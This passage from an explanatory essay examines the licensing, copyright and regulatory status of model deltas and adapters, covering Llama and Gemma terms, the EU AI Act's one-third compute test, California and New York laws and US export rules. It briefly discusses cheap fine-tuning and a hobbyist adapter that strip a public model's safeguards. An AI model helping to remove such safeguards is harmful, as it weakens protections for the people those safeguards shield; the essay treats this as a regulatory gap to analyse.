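Bernstein's argument is incomplete because a patch can infringe through its own contents, as Micro Star's game levels did. This hardly matters for a typical bug fix, which takes little from the original.

Patch-only terms also caused practical problems. A message in *license submission*, a discussion of whether qmail qualified as open source, pointed out that a group building a rival version might have no shared copy of the altered code to work on. Distributors such as Debian could fix bugs, but taking the program in a new direction was difficult. A reply objected that qmail's terms also stopped people from distributing compiled programs based on modified source. Bernstein eventually dropped these restrictions by putting qmail in the public domain, as Linux Pro Magazine reported in *Qmail is Public Domain* (2007). In *Information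 for distributors*, he still asks people not to change how other programs interact with qmail.

These rules kept people from confusing the original with altered versions, but didn't restrict distribution of the original. A qmail distributor could hand out the base and the delta together, whereas Vicuna's developers published a delta because Meta's licence didn't let them hand out the base. A model's delta can also prevent confusion about origin. Someone who downloads an official base, verifies its checksum and adds an adapter knows which weights came from whom, which is hard to tell from a merged model.

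### Llama, Gemma and Apache licences

Most current licences for open-weight models let people share modified copies, so developers don't have to release only a delta to comply. The licences do attach conditions to modified versions, and some of those conditions may apply to an adapter on its own.

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) lets users make "derivative works" and "modifications" but defines neither term. Anyone who distributes Llama, a derivative work of it, or a product containing either must display "Built with Llama" and supply a copy of the agreement with any Llama materials. Unlike a merged model, a plain LoRA contains none of Llama's weights, so these conditions apply to it only if it counts as a derivative work.

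Another condition depends on how someone made a model, whatever its file contains. People who use Llama or its output to "create, train, fine tune, or otherwise improve an AI model" must begin the model's name with "Llama" if they distribute it. Training an adapter for Llama certainly uses Llama, so the only doubt is whether an adapter alone is an "AI model". A cautious publisher can easily avoid the question by using the name. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* has the same rule. This rule reverses an older practice in software, where authors could require modified versions to use a different name so that nobody blamed them for other people's changes.

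Under the Llama licence, modifications belong to the user who makes them rather than to Meta. If a user breaks the terms, Meta can end the licence, and the user then has to delete the Llama materials. The termination clause doesn't mention the user's own modifications, so a developer could presumably keep an adapter but couldn't run it on Llama any more.

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover its earlier Gemma models, are clearer. They define "Model Derivatives" to include modifications to Gemma, works based on it, and any other model trained to perform similarly by transferring patterns from Gemma's weights or output. An adapter is almost certainly a modification of Gemma or a work based on it. A separate model that learned from Gemma's answers would also count, even though it contains none of Gemma's weights.

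Gemma's terms apply almost in full to an adapter released without the base weights. Its publisher has to include Google's use restrictions in binding terms, mark modified files, and supply the agreement and a short notice. If Google ends the agreement, the publisher must delete both Gemma and the derivatives.

Google changed its approach in spring 2026 by releasing Gemma 4 under the Apache License 2.0, according to noze's *Gemma 4 moves to Apache 2.0*. The Apache Software Foundation wrote this licence for software in 2004, and its definition of derivative works excludes those that "remain separable from" the original. An adapter in its own file is separable in the ordinary sense, because deleting it leaves the base unchanged. But the exclusion was probably meant for programs that use one another through a defined interface, whereas an adapter changes calculations inside the model.

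The answer matters little under the Apache licence, which lets people publish derivative works under their own terms. They have to include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed, which takes a few minutes. Under the Llama licence, too, leaving out the base model reduces the publisher's obligations more than the users'. Anyone who runs the adapter needs a copy of Llama, and Meta's conditions on that copy still apply, including its limits on acceptable use.

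### Whether copyright covers weights

A licence normally permits something that copyright would otherwise forbid. If copyright doesn't cover weights, Meta can probably enforce its terms only as a contract with people who accepted them. Meta assumed in its 2023 notice to GitHub that it owned a copyright in LLaMA. GitHub acted on the notice without a court ruling, and no court seems to have settled whether copyright covers weights.

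The main argument against copyright protection for weights is that no person writes them. American copyright requires a human author, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) a federal appeals court upheld the refusal to register a picture because the application listed a machine as its only author. A training program sets a model's billions of weights, and no developer chooses their individual values. The high cost of training doesn't strengthen the case for protection either. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a case about a telephone directory, the Supreme Court held that effort without creativity earns no copyright.

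Developers can reply that they choose the training text, the network's design and the answers to reward, much as a photographer chooses a scene and lets the camera record the details. American law also defines a computer program broadly, as instructions that a computer uses directly or indirectly to bring about a result, and weights might fit that definition. The comparison with photography is weak in that photographers can usually foresee roughly how a picture will look, whereas developers who repeat a training run with different random starting numbers get very different weights from the same choices. The case against protection therefore seems stronger, at least in the United States.

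The European Union also protects databases in which someone has invested heavily, even if making them took no creativity. But the items in the database must be independent of one another, and a single weight means nothing without the rest of the model.

A licence can bind the people who agreed to it even if copyright doesn't protect the material. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an American appeals court enforced the licence on a CD of telephone listings while assuming that copyright didn't protect the listings. The judges added that the licence wouldn't bind somebody who found the disc in the street. A person who accepts Meta's terms before downloading Llama resembles ProCD's customer, while a person who gets Llama from a torrent is more like the finder.

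Meta and Google try to close this gap by treating any use of their models as agreement, and Google applies its terms to Gemma wherever the user got it. But a court might not hold people to terms they never saw.

### Whether a delta derives from its base

Even if copyright covers a base model's weights, publishing a delta may not require permission. A merged model contains the base, so its publisher would need permission. An adapter arguably needs it too, because American law defines a derivative work as one "based upon" an earlier work. Every adjustment to the adapter during training responds to an error that the base and the adapter made together, and the finished adapter normally works only with that base. Micro Star lost although its files contained none of the original artwork, so an adapter could require permission even though it leaves out the base's numbers.

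However, Micro Star had taken the recognizable story of Duke Nukem, and the subtitle cases concerned film dialogue. It is hard to name anything similar that an adapter takes from a base. The adapter fits the way the base arranges what it has learned, but copyright doesn't normally protect technical features that another product must match to work with the original. In the Game Genie case, Judge Farris required a derivative work to incorporate part of the original in a concrete form. A plain LoRA stores none of the base's numbers, so a court that followed this ruling would probably find that it is not a derivative work.

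The answer could depend on what the file contains. If an adapter includes complete fine-tuned layers, or was initialised from part of the base, it may contain near-copies of some base weights. A publisher who wants to argue that the base is absent has a stronger case with a plain LoRA. A full weight difference falls between these two cases, because it reveals the base only to someone who also has the tuned model.

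A contract can also cover more than copyright does. Anyone who accepts the Gemma terms agrees to follow Google's conditions for everything that counts as a derivative under those terms, even if a court would define the word more narrowly.

### The European Union's one-third test

How AI laws apply to a delta generally depends more on who developed the model and how much computing power they used than on whether the delta resembles the base. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. The provider must document the model, inform businesses that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.

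Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the rule of thumb is that a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Someone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if its generality, capabilities or systemic risk change significantly. The approximate threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

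For some dense large language models, which use all their weights on every piece of text, the European Commission approximates training compute as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training text. A dense model with 8 billion weights that trained on 15 trillion tokens gives these figures:

| | Tokens | Calculations |
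|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| One third of the original | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Fine-tuning on a small dataset | 10 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ |

The developer could repeat the fine-tuning almost 500,000 times before reaching the threshold. Vicuna would also have been far below it, since LMSYS used about a 700th of the chip time that it took to train the original LLaMA 13B.

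Training an adapter instead of the whole model reduces the number of calculations by much less than it reduces the file size. The formula counts six calculations per weight for each token. Two produce the model's answer, two pass the error back through the network, and two work out how to change each weight. LoRA avoids most of the last two because the base's weights stay fixed, but the text and the error still have to pass through the base. The fine-tuning run in the table would therefore need roughly 3.2 × 10¹⁷ calculations with LoRA, about a third fewer than training the whole model, even if the adapter were a thousandth of the model's size.

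Modifiers who can't find out or estimate the original figure use a fixed threshold instead. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². For a model with "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models, it is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

Modifiers who exceed the threshold have to document only their own changes and new training data, unless the original model has systemic risk. In that case they take on the full duties for such models, including assessing risks and notifying the European Commission. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This suggests it expects the original provider to anticipate smaller changes. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes it as exceptional for a modifier to become a provider.

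Computing power is a poor measure of what a modification does, though. Further training can remove a model's safeguards with little computing power, and the 26-byte adapter raised Qwen's maths score by 15 percentage points. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission can judge individual cases differently.

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose a second check of whether the modification creates or increases a risk. They imagine a fine-tuned model that falsely accuses a law professor of a crime because its training data included several news reports of similar accusations at the same institution. Training on a few articles would take almost no computing, but the false accusation would still harm the professor. Hacker and Holweg also argue that anyone who substantially modifies a model should count as its manufacturer under the EU's product liability rules, and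 could then have to pay for damage that a defect causes.

They recommend keeping a copy of the base so that testers can find out whether a harmful answer comes from the original or the modification. A separate delta makes this easy for anyone who has the base, and serves the same purpose as the patch files in clause 4.

The guidelines also suggest that control of the weights may help determine who made a modification. For example, when OpenAI's customers fine-tune a model through its API, they supply the examples but never hold the weights, so OpenAI might count as the modifier. A later document from the EU's AI Office also links responsibility to the extent of the modification and control over the result, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

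Hobbyists have further protection because the duties apply only to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity. A free release can still be commercial, but *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025) explains that EU guidance doesn't normally count hobbyists' occasional releases as commercial. Open-source releases are exempt from some duties if the weights are public and the licence permits free use and sharing. A delta for a private base presumably wouldn't qualify, because the public would have only part of the finished model.

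The one-third test doesn't seem to have changed in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) mentions no new threshold for modifications, but it reports that on 2 August the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models.

The EU also banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban covers systems sold for this purpose and systems without reasonable safeguards against it. Under the AI Act, a model becomes a system only when someone combines it with other components, such as a user interface. A website that runs a likeness adapter for its visitors could therefore break the ban, but someone who only posts the adapter file probably doesn't supply an AI system. Britain's new offence can cover the adapter file itself.

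### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by calling the last part of training fine-tuning. For example, if a company uses 9 × 10²⁵ calculations for the first stage and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model crosses the threshold.

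If someone else adds an adapter to such a model, the company's computing total doesn't count as theirs. A person is a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, that much computing themselves. The small fine-tuning run in the earlier example used about one 200-millionth of that amount.

A frontier developer's own deltas may require a public report under SB 53, which applies before or when a developer releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. If the developer had already released the base and then published an adapter that greatly changed its abilities, customers could build the new version immediately. The developer would struggle to argue that it had released nothing new because customers had to combine the files.

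As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, seems to count fine-tuning in much the same way as California's law, so an outsider's ordinary adapter should fall outside it too. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered some models trained by distillation from a frontier model, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

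### Export controls on weights

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued its AI Diffusion rule, which mostly concerned chips but also restricted exports of model weights for the first time. The restriction covered non-public weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Open-weight models were exempt because anyone abroad could already download them.

Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, under the new administration, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. This left no export control aimed specifically at weights, and American restrictions on AI exports have since concentrated on chips.

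Nobody had to decide whether the rule covered deltas. An adapter contains numbers that help determine a model's answers, so it could count as part of the tuned model's weights. Its publisher could object that training the adapter itself took far fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. But sending a full weight difference to a foreign customer who already had the closed base would have been equivalent to sending the new model. Officials would have had a strong reason to treat it that way, because companies could otherwise have exported each new version as a difference from the last.

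The same file would have been almost useless to a customer without the base. A rule meant to keep powerful models out of certain countries has to control the base first, and a delta becomes a concern mainly once a country already has the base.

### When nobody is responsible for the joined model

Suppose a hobbyist publishes a free adapter that removes the safeguards of a public model, and somebody downloads both and combines them at home. The base model's provider has duties for the model it released, but it didn't make or approve the adapter. The hobbyist used far too little computing power to become a provider under the EU guidelines or a frontier developer in California. The person who combines the files doesn't supply the result to anyone, so the duties for putting a model on the market don't apply to them either.

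Publishing the merged model instead wouldn't change this under the one-third test, because merging takes almost no computing. It would matter for the licence, because the hobbyist would then be distributing the base. For small modifications, the AI laws mostly apply to the base and its developer, while licences apply to the base and sometimes to the delta. Authorities who want to act against the hobbyist have to rely on other laws, such as Britain's offences for image generators, which depend on what someone made the file to do.

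A large company might train the 8-billion-weight model on another 6 trillion tokens, which would exceed the one-third threshold, then publish only the full weight difference and argue that a file nobody can run isn't a model. The Commission would probably reject this argument, because the threshold measures training and any buyer with the public base could assemble the result. But the guidelines are written for modified models, and a court might have to decide whether a company has put one on the market when its customers add the difference to the base themselves.
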